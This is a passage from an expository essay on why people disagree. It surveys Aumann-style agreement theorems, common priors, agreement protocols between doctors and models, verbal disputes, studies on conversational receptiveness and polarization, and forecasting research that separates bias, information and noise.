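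Sharing opinions should remove these disagreements because of a theorem in *Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson, 2002). If two people share a prior, neither can publicly predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own. Suppose Alice says her estimate is 90%. Someone with the same prior who knew only that would also estimate 90%. Bob knows her estimate and more, and his extra knowledge may move the estimate either way. But if that knowledge could be expected to lower the estimate, the estimate should already have been below 90%.

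The result holds only for public predictions, so Aaronson overstates it when he applies it to what Alice privately expects. In the game with nine cards, Anna says 1/3 while knowing that Ben will answer 1/2. But if she announced that his answer would be higher than hers, she would be wrong. She would expect a higher answer only if she had seen {1, 2, 3}, so Ben would learn from her announcement which group she had seen, and he would answer 1/3 too.

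Real people make such predictions easily. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) gives the example of John and Mary, who both glimpse a passing car. John says it is six years old and Mary says three. Mary can usually predict, correctly, that John's next guess will be more than three. Cowen and Hanson report that people also behave this way in laboratory experiments. At least one of the theorem's conditions must therefore fail for real people.

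### How long a conversation has to be

One might suspect that agreement simply takes too long. Aaronson expected this when he began his research, because people know an enormous number of things and have limited time to talk. He found the opposite. If two people with a common prior take turns to announce their estimates of a probability, the number of messages they need before they are within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, is at most:

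1 / (δ × ε²)

They need at most 1,000 messages for a 90% chance of being within 10 percentage points of each other. For a 75% chance of being within 25 points, which Aaronson thinks would transform public debate about climate change, they need at most 64. Each message can simply say whether the speaker's estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with that of a bystander who had heard the whole conversation. With these short messages, the number needed grows in the same way as ε and δ shrink, but Aaronson's proof multiplies it by about 3,000, a figure he did not try to reduce.

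The formula does not include how much each person knows. To see why, we can square a person's estimate in each situation possible under the shared prior and average the results. This average rises as the person learns more, because knowledge pushes estimates towards 0 or 1. It is 0.25 for someone who always says 50%, and 0.5 for someone who always knows the answer to a question with even odds, since they say 0 half the time and 1 half the time.

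When Ben hears Anna's estimate and revises his own, the average square of his estimate ends up higher than hers by the average squared gap between them. If they are still more than ε apart with probability at least δ, this increase is more than δ × ε². Anna's reply then adds at least as much again. No estimate is above 1, so the average square can't be either, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such increases. This limit doesn't depend on how many facts Anna and Ben know. They can stop early because they only need to agree with each other. Learning everything the other knows could take far longer.

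The guarantee holds on average over the situations they thought possible. Both can expect to agree within that many messages, but they may need more if they are unlucky, and there is no guarantee if their shared prior is badly wrong about the world. Aaronson also designed a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate ideal reasoners, but he concedes that it is not practical. The work it takes doesn't depend on how much they know either, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion for the 90% chance of coming within 10 points.

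### What follows for differences in experience

Different experience can cause ideal reasoners with a common prior to disagree, but the disagreement cannot last once they both know about it. This is true even if they can't put some of their evidence into words, because how confident someone is reflects all of their evidence. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee who have lived through different rates of inflation should each treat a colleague's forecast as a summary of what that colleague has seen. They meet regularly and hear each other's views, so if their forecasts still differ, their different experiences are at most part of the explanation.

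No real person is an ideal reasoner, but Cowen and Hanson review how far one can relax the conditions. John and Mary don't need to know each other's exact estimates of the car's age. If it is common knowledge only that his estimate is at least as high as hers, the two must be equal. They also don't need to be certain that they heard each other correctly, are both honest, and mean the same thing by their words. If each sees only a small chance that one of these conditions fails, their estimates can differ only by a correspondingly small amount. They can even have many biases, as long as each has a clear-headed part that corrects for them, as a sensible chief executive corrects for the sales department's exaggerations before making a public statement.

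Disagreement is harder to analyze when people try to follow Bayes's rule but can't do all the calculations. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, showed that if two such people pass some simple consistency checks and still knowingly disagree, they must also disagree about the average size of somebody's errors. That average is taken over all possible situations, so it doesn't depend on which one is real, and private information about the world doesn't help anyone estimate it. A disagreement between such people about the age of a car therefore rests on a disagreement about who makes mistakes.

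Aumann raised this possibility himself. He noticed that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. Given his theorem, this could mean that they lack a common prior, or that they suspect each other of systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think.

### Whether people should have the same prior

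Aumann took the idea of a common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different credences. Cowen and Hanson found that the common prior was the one condition they could not relax. If Anna starts with odds of 6:1 and Ben with odds of 1:6, they can tell each other everything and still disagree.

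Aaronson argues for common priors by repeatedly asking why two people's priors differ. Suppose Alice and Bob have different priors. Something must have caused the difference, such as their careers, friends or kindergarten teachers. Before that influence, their priors were the same. So their supposed priors are really credences they reached from the same prior after different experiences, and Aumann's theorem applies to those. One can repeat this argument for every influence until only their genes are left. Cowen and Hanson doubt that genes could explain the remaining differences, since people can form detailed opinions on far more topics than there are bits of information in human DNA. And if Alice knew that she would hold the opposite opinion with different genes, she might wonder why she should trust her own opinion.

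Aaronson nevertheless rejects common priors. He points out that a Sunday school teacher is partly setting a five-year-old's prior, not just providing evidence for the child to update a prior over all possible religions. This is a good reply to the regress, which depends on treating everything that shapes a belief as evidence for or against it. A kindergarten teacher can influence how plausible Alice finds things without giving her any evidence about them, just as Cohen feared that Oxford had influenced him.

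It is also hard to say what would determine the correct prior. If human genes determined it, intelligent aliens would have a different one, and Alice would have the same trouble explaining why hers was better than theirs. Mathematics might determine it, for instance by giving a higher probability to sequences of experiences that a shorter computer program could produce. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody has to choose one. Aaronson suggests that having different priors is a large part of what makes Alice and Bob different people. He doesn't think every prior is rational, because almost any belief would then be justified under some prior. His position leaves open how many rational priors there are, which is part of the philosophical dispute over permissivism.

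#### Pre-priors

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) considers what people believe about where their priors came from. He starts with an extreme case in which you are convinced that fleas sing, then learn that an experimenter altered your brain to give you odd beliefs. It would seem irrational to keep the conviction. He then asks whether a prior that came from ordinary chance is any better.

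Standard models can't address this, because in them everyone always knows everyone's prior and nobody can ask how likely a different one was. Hanson therefore imagines a person before anyone has received a prior. This person's credences, the "pre-prior", cover both what the world is like and who will receive which prior. He then requires the two to fit together:

pre-prior probability of a claim, given who received which prior = probability of the claim under one's own prior

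Suppose Anna's prior gives the reading programme an 86% chance of working and Ben's gives it 14%. By Hanson's condition, Anna's pre-prior must put the chance at 86% if she received the hopeful prior and Ben the sceptical one, and at 14% if they received each other's. She must therefore believe that the programme is much more likely to work when she, rather than Ben, is the hopeful one. If she thinks that swapping their priors would have made no difference to whether the programme works, the two figures would have to be equal, and her prior could not differ from Ben's.

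In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson summarises what such a person has to believe as "my prior had special origins". Few scientific accounts of how people come to differ would support this. If there is a gene for optimism, a brother and sister have the same chance of inheriting it, whichever of them has more reason to be optimistic. Hanson concludes that people who agree about how such differences arise should have the same prior.

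The writer Wei Dai objected with an example about a robot, which the essay *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether the robot will expect coins to land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. To satisfy Hanson's condition, the robot would have to believe that coins actually favour heads whenever the programmer's flip gave it the two-thirds prior. That is absurd, because the programmer's flip doesn't affect how other coins land.

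Hanson could accept this and say that the robot should give up its prior once it learns about the flip. But the robot has not broken any law of probability, and Hanson's condition doesn't specify what it should believe instead. Anna has the same difficulty. She might adopt the average of her prior and Ben's, or the average across all parents or all human beings, but the argument gives no reason to think any of these is more accurate than her current prior. Hanson replied that he was only adding one constraint on rational belief, and that it was too much to ask for a method of becoming fully rational from any starting point.

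The essay also questions why a rule about pre-priors should apply to people who don't have any. It still accepts that Hanson's examples have intuitive force, and that it is reasonable for two people to average their beliefs if they discover that they differ only because of genetic chance. Aaronson finds the examples less compelling. He accepts that Alice can calculate what she would believe if she had Bob's prior, but thinks there is a "tremendous gap" between calculating that belief and adopting it.

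Hanson's argument is strongest against a prior that a person can trace to chance and has no other reason to trust. It gives Anna a good reason to be less sure of a hunch she attributes to her cheerful temperament, but it doesn't show that there is one prior everyone should have.

### Trusting one's own reasoning more

Cowen and Hanson suggest that one kind of prior is enough to cause disagreement: an inborn tendency to think that one reasons better than others. People don't also need to be born with different opinions about cars, taxes and reading programmes. Their first impressions vary by chance, depending on their mood, how they first heard about a topic and whatever else was on their mind. Believing that their own judgement is superior then keeps them from correcting that impression when they meet somebody with a different one.

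As evidence that people overrate themselves, Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field.

With a prior of this kind, John believes that he reasons better than Mary, but would accept that if he had been Mary he would have believed the reverse. Which of them reasons better may depend on their education, intelligence and experience, but it can't depend on which of them one happens to be. People readily see this mistake in others. They complain about the manager who trusts his own judgement over that of better-qualified engineers, or the school administrator who thinks his son deserves the prize. Cowen and Hanson therefore call most disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break rules of reasoning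 that they hold others to. They don't mean that people lie about their opinions, and they think that self-deception usually hides the problem.

Cowen and Hanson support this with a rough calculation. Suppose one person in ten thousand were free of such priors, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations with random partners. About a thousand pairs of people without such priors should have met and stopped disagreeing, except about values and the like. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pair. But nobody has looked for them systematically, and two people who quietly agree about everything would attract little attention.

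The surveys show that many people think too highly of themselves, since nearly half of sociologists can't all reach the top ten. They don't show that this keeps people arguing. A test would have to compare how long people who overrate their reasoning go on disagreeing with how long others do. "Prior" may also be the wrong word. People may think well of their own judgement because they remember their successes better than their failures, or because they enjoy thinking well of it, and evidence might correct these errors or motives.

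### Agreement through a track record

Aumann's theorem requires people to start from the same prior and do calculations that nobody could carry out. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replaced both requirements with one that people can check. Their example is a doctor and a machine-learning model predicting how patients will do. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can see things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, the two take turns announcing a probability until their probabilities are close, and later they find out what happened.

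Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Collina and colleagues require slightly more, which they call conversation calibration. Among the cases where the model predicted 40% and the doctor then predicted 70%, the outcome should have occurred 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of predictions, and for the model's predictions that follow the doctor's.

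If both sides meet this condition over a long run of cases, they come within ε of each other in at most 1/(δε²) rounds, in all but a fraction δ of cases. This is Aaronson's formula, and it holds for a similar reason. When the doctor's reply differs from the model's estimate and is calibrated in this way, its average squared error is smaller than the model's by the square of the difference. Each round of disagreement therefore makes the predictions more accurate, and since errors can't fall below zero, the disagreement has to end. Ideal Bayesians with a correct common prior meet the condition automatically, so their agreement is a special case.

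The doctor and the model might still agree too early, like Anna and Ben with their two coins. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that there is a limit to how much accuracy they can lose this way. It requires each side to do at least as well as the best simple rule it could have applied to its own information, again taking the other's last answer into account. Under suitable conditions, the final predictions are then at least as accurate as those of the best rule of the same kind that uses both sides' information. Ideal Bayesians who agree are always at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of everything the two of them know. Anna and Ben can still agree too early, because no weighted sum of two fair coin flips predicts whether they match better than guessing.

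These results make agreement less dependent on common priors. The doctor and the model may start with any beliefs, because the patients' outcomes correct them both. But they need a long series of similar questions with known answers, which weather forecasters and doctors have and philosophers arguing about free will, like van Inwagen and Lewis, do not. Collina and colleagues supply a method that makes the model's replies meet the condition, but one would have to measure whether doctors' replies do.

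### Messages that change on the way

Even people with a common prior may never agree if they get their evidence through others. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, studied a version of the game of telephone. Many independent sources each have some evidence about whether, say, avocados are good for cholesterol. Each sends a message through a chain of people to a listener who updates perfectly by Bayes's rule. At every step, the message may change from favourable to unfavourable or the reverse, by accident or on purpose.

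Suppose this chance is 10% in both directions. After 20 steps, 50.6% of the messages that arrive will be favourable if avocados are good for cholesterol, and 49.4% if they are not. A listener with enough messages could detect this difference. Now suppose that avocados are not good for cholesterol, and that people turn bad news into good news 10.5% of the time instead of 10%. Then 50.7% of the messages will be favourable. A listener who isn't sure whether the figure is 10% or 10.5% can't tell, however many messages arrive, whether avocados are good for cholesterol or people are slightly biased towards good news about them.

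Jackson and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. If listeners know the relative rates of the two kinds of error exactly, they can learn the truth from enough sources, however long the chains are. If they are even slightly uncertain about those rates, the amount they can learn falls towards zero as the chains get longer, however many sources there are. A health scientist close to the research may therefore become nearly certain, while someone at the end of a long chain rationally stays near the prior they both started with. The listener could learn more by comparing messages from chains of different lengths, but people seldom know how long a chain is.

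The disagreement between the scientist and the distant listener does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because their credences are not common knowledge. If they met, the listener should treat the scientist's opinion as excellent evidence. Jackson and colleagues remark that any noise in that conversation would again allow disagreement, but the results that Cowen and Hanson review show that a small chance of misunderstanding allows only a small difference. Long chains of messages can therefore explain why people who have never spoken to each other hold different beliefs, but they don't explain well why two people who trust each other still disagree after a long, clear conversation.

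## Failures of communication

People often say that informed people would agree if they only talked calmly. The agreement theorems seem to support this, at least for people with a common prior who hear each other clearly. But the claim assumes several things about real conversations:

1. The two people mean the same things by their words.
2. They can put the relevant evidence into words in the time they have.
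3. Each believes what the other reports.
4. A hostile tone is what has kept them from agreeing.

Anna and Ben could be perfectly polite and still misunderstand each other, leave out something important, or not believe what they hear.

### Arguing about a word

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with a story by the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always keeping the trunk between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that he does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone in the argument agreed on how the man and the squirrel had moved.

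Chalmers points out that people can have a verbal dispute like this one without each using a private meaning. Both may intend "go round" in whatever sense other English speakers use it, and one of them may be wrong about what that sense is.

People often can't define their words well enough to compare definitions, so Chalmers recommends restating the claim without the disputed word or its synonyms, as Anna and Ben could do with "works". The two sides then look for something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they find it, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't, it was probably verbal. People arguing about whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used the knife, while people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may find nothing left to dispute except how astronomers ought to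 talk.

Many disputes are partly verbal. Suppose Anna is 90% sure that a reading programme "works" and Ben is only 20% sure. Anna means that pupils read better at the end of the year, while Ben means that they still read better when they leave school. When they discuss the two questions separately, they find that both are 90% sure of the improvement at the end of the year, and that Anna is 40% sure it will last until pupils leave school, compared with Ben's 20%. They therefore agree on the first question and are 20 points apart on the second, although they had seemed to be 70 points apart.

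A verbal dispute can still be worth having. If the school had promised to pay for the programme for as long as it "works", the meaning of that word would determine whether the school had to keep paying. The test can also fail when a word is so basic that people have no other way to state what they disagree about. In a language whose only moral term was "good", banning that word would stop every moral argument without settling any. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English. Cohnitz notes that other philosophers have questioned whether verbal disputes in general are easy to detect, or easy to resolve once detected.

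Nobody knows what share of lasting disagreements are verbal. Chalmers's impression is that verbal disputes, mixed with real disagreement, run through the philosophical literature on almost every question of the form "What is X?", but he has not counted them. He expects the test to give different results for different people. Some philosophers who argue about free will might find that they agree about how far people would be morally responsible if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything they did. Chalmers thinks van Inwagen's disputes are more about whether people could have acted otherwise, so banning the words "free will" would probably not have ended van Inwagen's disagreement with Lewis.

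### Ambiguity and the agreement theorem

Aumann's theorem assumes that both people are assessing the same claim. In *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, Halpern and Kets (2012) proved that people with a common prior can agree to disagree if this assumption is dropped. Their example has only one possible situation, so Anna and Ben must share a prior and both know everything about the world. A certain sentence is true in this situation as Anna understands it and false as Ben understands it. If each knows how the other understands the sentence, it is common knowledge that Anna is certain it is true and Ben is certain it is false. Aumann's proof compares two calculations of the probability of one claim, but Anna and Ben are assessing different claims.

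If neither of them has realized that the sentence is ambiguous, they may not notice the problem. Anna will think they both accept it, and Ben will think they both reject it.

Halpern and Kets also proved a limit on how much disagreement ambiguity can explain. If Anna and Ben share a prior and their credences in the sentence are common knowledge, those credences can differ by at most the probability that the sentence is true on one reading and false on the other. This probability comes from their shared prior, taken over all the situations they have not ruled out between them. Ambiguity alone could therefore explain Anna's 90% and Ben's 20% only if there was at least a 70% chance that the two meanings of "works" gave different answers. That is possible if reading programmes usually produce gains that fade, but a slight difference in meaning could not produce such a large gap.

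Evidence can be ambiguous too. Halpern and Kets note that one person may see a smile as friendly, another as hiding contempt, and a third as a sign of sexual interest. If a school inspector describes the pupils' progress as "satisfactory", Anna may read this as praise and Ben as a polite complaint. Halpern and Kets showed that two people who receive the same ambiguous message can rationally end up with different credences, even if they share a prior and understand that others may read the message differently.

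### Not knowing what is missing

Even when their words are clear, people can only ask for information if they realise they lack it. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) tested whether people notice when they have heard only half a story. They asked 1,261 Americans to read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain, and both choices carried risks.

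A control group of 252 people read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Another 503 people read only the arguments for merging and the neutral fact, and 506 read only the arguments for staying separate and the neutral fact. Everyone then recommended what the school should do.

In the control group, 55% recommended merging. The figure was 33 percentage points higher among people who read only the arguments for merging, and 32 points lower among those who read only the arguments for staying separate. People with half the arguments rated the adequacy of their information as highly as the control group did, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident that their recommendation was the best (71 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 65). In every group, people expected most others to agree with them.

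Gehlbach and colleagues then gave a second article, containing the missing arguments, to about half of the people who had read a one-sided article. The researchers had predicted that first impressions would persist. Most people did keep their original recommendation, but about a third changed it, and the group as a whole then recommended merging about as often as the control group. The group's average confidence fell from 71 to 67.

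This supports the view that talking helps, since people changed their minds when they learned what they had been missing. But the experiment made changing one's mind unusually easy. The school was fictional, nobody had defended a position in front of an opponent, and a researcher who knew what information each person lacked supplied it. In a real conversation, Anna has to guess what she knows that Ben doesn't, and he may not think to ask. People do seem open to new information, as participants rated their curiosity about a second article at 70 out of 100 on average, but they didn't feel they needed it to make a good decision.

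### Too many arguments

A person who knows a subject well usually has many reasons for their opinion. *Why We Disagree*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a hypothetical example in which Alice and Bob disagree about how likely humanity is to die out in the next ten years. Alice spends five hours writing out her case. Bob has heard some of her arguments before and quickly thinks of replies to most of the others. He posts one objection, and after they write back and forth for hours over several days, he admits that she is right on that point. His opinion hardly moves, because he has many other arguments that don't depend on that one.

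The same thing would happen to someone who followed Bayes's rule perfectly. Suppose Ben started at 50%, and a single argument with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 moved him to 20% (odds of 1:4). If Anna persuades him that the argument is worthless, he goes back to 50%. But if ten independent arguments of equal strength moved him to 20%, each has a likelihood ratio of about 0.87 (since 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 1/4), and giving up one takes him only to 22%. Anna would have to defeat five to bring him to 33%, and discussing each one might take an evening.

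Anna has won the argument they were having and Ben still disagrees, so she may think he is stubborn. He may think she is making too much of a detail. Neither has made a mistake, although Ben should perhaps move a little further than 22%. If he was sure of an argument that turned out to be worthless, he has some reason to be less sure of the other nine.

The calculation changes if his arguments are not independent. If all ten rely on the assumption that the school's reading tests are unreliable, Anna could refute all of them by showing that the tests are reliable. Some structured methods of discussion are designed to find such shared assumptions, but people may never uncover them in an ordinary conversation.

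People could also avoid most of this work by exchanging credences instead of arguments, because Aaronson's limit on the number of messages does not depend on how much each person knows. So the number of arguments explains why debating them one at a time is slow, but not why Ben gives so little weight to Anna's still being 90% sure after hearing his arguments. He must doubt her evidence or her judgement, or start from a different prior.

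### Believing what the other person reports

Even modest distrust can make a report nearly worthless. Suppose Ben thinks the programme has a 20% chance of working, and Anna tells him that its trial had a favourable result. Such a result has a 90% chance if the programme works and 10% if it does not, so its likelihood ratio is 9. If Ben believes her, his estimate rises to 69%.

If he thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna would call the result favourable whatever it was, he would expect to hear her report 95% of the time if the programme works and 55% of the time if it does not. The ratio is only about 1.7, so his estimate of the probability that the programme works rises to 30%. If he puts the chance that she would say it regardless at 10%, his estimate rises to 54%. She could solve the problem by handing him the published trial, but she has no such document for what she noticed in ten years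 of teaching.

People may be most distrustful in the disagreements that evidence could settle. In *The misery of misbelief*, Molnar and Loewenstein (2026) ran four online studies with 2,027 American adults to find out what bothers people about others' beliefs. They compared beliefs that people saw as incorrect with those they saw as merely different. Some participants recalled a disagreement from their own lives, such as one with somebody who had different priorities about living together before marriage, or one with a friend who thought that soda and fast food were harmless. Those who recalled an incorrect belief reported feeling more disturbed, frustrated and upset.

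These memories probably differed in other ways too, since a friend's diet can harm the friend. Molnar and Loewenstein therefore also gave people short fictional stories, such as one about a neighbour who thought a politician was corrupt. Everyone read the same basic facts, but the researchers called the neighbour's beliefs "different" for some participants and "incorrect" for others. Participants who read "incorrect" were more disturbed.

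In another study, participants read an invented social media post that opposed their own view on a topic such as climate change or policing. The surer they were that the writer was wrong, the more likely they said they would be to distrust, avoid or block that person. Being sure that the writer's belief was different from their own did not predict avoidance. Molnar and Loewenstein suggest that people react this way because false beliefs can lead to harmful decisions and threaten their sense that they share a reality with others. They also suggest that people may take false beliefs as a sign that the other person is biased or irrational, which psychologists connect with naive realism, the conviction that one sees things objectively.

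In *The difference between 'agree to disagree' and 'you're wrong'* (2026), an article about these studies, Molnar and Loewenstein warn that bringing facts into a dispute about values can make it nastier. If Ben says he would rather spend the money on music lessons, Anna can accept that he has other priorities, but if he adds that the programme doesn't work, she may decide that he is wrong. The warning is plausible, though the studies relied on what people said they felt or would do in situations they remembered or imagined. It is also of limited use to Anna and Ben, because they could avoid a quarrel by talking only about priorities, but one of them would still be mistaken about the programme.

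### What a better tone changes

Tone is easier to study than trust because researchers can measure it in the words people use. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm to recognise language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. They later turned the results into a "recipe" that anybody could follow. Minson (2026) teaches it in *How to Disagree Better* with the acronym HEAR: hedge your claims, emphasise agreement, acknowledge the other person's view, and reframe things in positive terms. Anna might say "I understand why your brother's experience makes you cautious, and I think this programme may be different" instead of "Your brother doesn't prove anything."

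People can express disagreement receptively without conceding anything. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) collected internet forum comments that told people they had behaved badly in a personal conflict. An AI model rewrote the comments in a more receptive style, and about 98% of the new versions still gave the same verdict. In an experiment, 200 participants rated the receptive versions of human-written comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also expected the person who had asked for advice to be more likely to listen, although the experiment did not test this.

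Receptive language seems to make disagreements less hostile. Yeomans and colleagues had government executives discuss contentious policies, and partners saw those who wrote more receptively as better teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict their partners' judgments, so people may not know how they come across. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them, though calmer topics might explain part of the difference. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* reports experiments in which training one person to be receptive also led their political opponent to reply more receptively.

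The evidence that tone changes beliefs is much weaker. People thought messages written with the recipe were more persuasive, but that doesn't show the messages changed their minds. In *Beyond persuasion*, Minson, Hagmann and Luo (2023) asked supporters of COVID-19 vaccines to write to vaccine-hesitant people. These readers found writers trained in receptiveness more reasonable and trustworthy than writers without the training. But the trained writers were only as persuasive as those told simply to be as persuasive as possible.

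Experiments on whole conversations had similar results. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, paired 1,574 people who disagreed about gun laws to chat online. In some pairs, an AI assistant suggested politer or more understanding ways for one person to phrase their messages. de Jong (2024), in *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, matched 582 Labour and Conservative voters for ten-minute chats without a moderator. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans talk with a civil AI chatbot that claimed to support one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with them.

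| Experiment | Feelings about the other side | Participants' own opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | Partners of people with the assistant rated the conversation 4 percentage points better and were 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents | Moved slightly, but no more than in chats without the assistant |
| de Jong | More sympathy for the other party's voters, but a smaller gain when the two people's views were further apart | No significant change |
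| Kim and colleagues | Warmer after talking with a chatbot from the other party, most of all when it agreed with them | No significant change |

The improvements in feeling did not last where researchers checked. Argyle and colleagues found no trace of them after almost three months, and Kim and colleagues found that the warmer feelings had gone after a month. Kim and colleagues are also cautious about the warmth people felt after a chatbot from the other party disagreed with them, because it disappeared when the analysis included only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

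These experiments are a hard test for the idea that calm talk leads to agreement, because most of the questions were about policies, which depend on values as well as facts. Gun owners and their critics could share every statistic and still want different laws. Each experiment also involved only one short conversation, and a kinder tone may matter more over many conversations. In the vaccine experiments, people became 50% more willing to talk to someone on the other side after learning about receptiveness and hearing that the other person had learned about it too. More conversations would give people more time to define their words, find out what the other person hasn't heard, and work through their arguments. But time and goodwill don't guarantee agreement, as van Inwagen and Lewis found.

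## Differences in reasoning skill, and random error

Anna and Ben may still disagree after they have compared their evidence and settled what they mean by "works". Each is then likely to think that the other isn't reasoning well, and there is an argument for this. The evidence they share supports one answer, but they have given two, so at least one of them has misjudged it. Whoever misjudged it must be the worse reasoner.

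The first two steps are open to doubt, since people rarely share all their evidence and philosophers dispute whether it always supports just one answer. But even if both steps are true and somebody has therefore made a mistake, it doesn't follow that this person reasons worse, because good reasoners make mistakes too. Anna might give a slightly different answer on a Monday than on a Friday, or if she had read the same reports in another order. This random variation can make two equally skilled people disagree.

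### How far apart equals can be

Suppose the school asks Anna and Ben what percentage of pupils will pass a reading test in June. They have seen the same records, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which means that about two-thirds of their estimates fall within 10 points of the right answer. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then:

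standard deviation of the gap between them = √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1

average gap = √(2/π) × 14.1 ≈ 11.3

Each person's estimate is on average only 8 points from the right answer, so the two estimates tend to be further from each other than from the right answer. They will be more than 20 points apart about one time in six.

Now suppose that Ben's errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, so Anna is the better judge. She will come closer to the right answer on about 63% of questions, and he will on the other 37%. If they disagree once and she turns out to be closer, the likelihood ratio in favour of her being the better judge, rather than him, is only about 1.7 (63 divided by 37). If they counted who came closer, they would need about 40 questions for Anna to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

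Noise of this size can't explain every disagreement. Anna's 90% and Ben's 20% are 70 points apart, which is five times the standard deviation of the gap. Two equals with these errors would practically never differ by so much. Averaging repeated judgements also reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a difference in priors. If Anna and Ben each made their estimate on ten separate days, with fresh errors each time, noise alone would typically leave their averages less than 4 points apart.

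### What forecasters' records show

A long record can reveal skill that a single disagreement can't. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored forecasting tournaments. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people estimated the probabilities of hundreds of events. For example, they estimated how likely Serbia was to become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011, which did not happen.

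The researchers randomly assigned some people to a tutorial on probability and some to teams that debated each other's forecasts. At the end of each year, they named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and let them work together the next year. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

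Thirty days before the answers became known, untrained people working alone scored 0.19 on average and superforecasters 0.08 (lower is better). About a fifth of these questions ended in a change from the status quo, so someone who knew this and gave change a 20% chance every time would have scored about 0.16, better than the average untrained forecaster. Superforecasters were selected for their accuracy in one year and stayed ahead in later years, which luck alone wouldn't explain. But they also had good teammates, so their scores overstate how much better each would have done alone.

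Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, asked what made some forecasters more accurate. Their BIN model divides the quality of forecasts into bias, information and noise, which they explain with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing about the flips should say 25%. Someone who sees the first flip should say 50% if it is heads and 0% if it is tails, and this variation comes from information. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased, and will say 36% before seeing any flips. Someone who mistakes an unrelated coin for the first flip will also say 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

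In this game, different evidence and noise can produce the same disagreement. Anna's and Ben's estimates will be 50 points apart half the time if Anna sees the first flip and Ben the second, and also if each sees a different unrelated coin. We could distinguish the two cases only by comparing the estimates with the outcomes of many rounds.

The BIN model makes this comparison across many real questions. Bias is the tendency to put the probability of change too high or too low in general, information is the part of the variation in forecasts that goes with what happened, and noise is the rest. Satopää and colleagues then estimated how much each contributed to the advantage of one group over another, as a percentage of the less accurate group's expected Brier score:

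| Comparison | Actual Brier scores | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people in teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
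| Superforecasters against trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 0.19 to 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Lower noise contributed most in every comparison. It accounted for half of the superforecasters' estimated advantage over untrained individuals, lower bias for about a third, and better information for about a sixth. Although the tutorial warned people against biases such as overconfidence, it helped those working alone almost entirely by reducing their noise. Satopää and colleagues also estimated that, if the less accurate groups became perfect, roughly 50% of the improvement would come from removing all noise, 25% from removing bias, and 25% from complete information.

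So noise and skill partly overlap as explanations, because much of a good forecaster's skill lies in being less noisy. If a superforecaster and an untrained person disagree about an election, it is reasonable to suspect the untrained person's judgement because of the superforecaster's record. Two untrained people who disagree have no such reason to blame each other, and both may be quite noisy.

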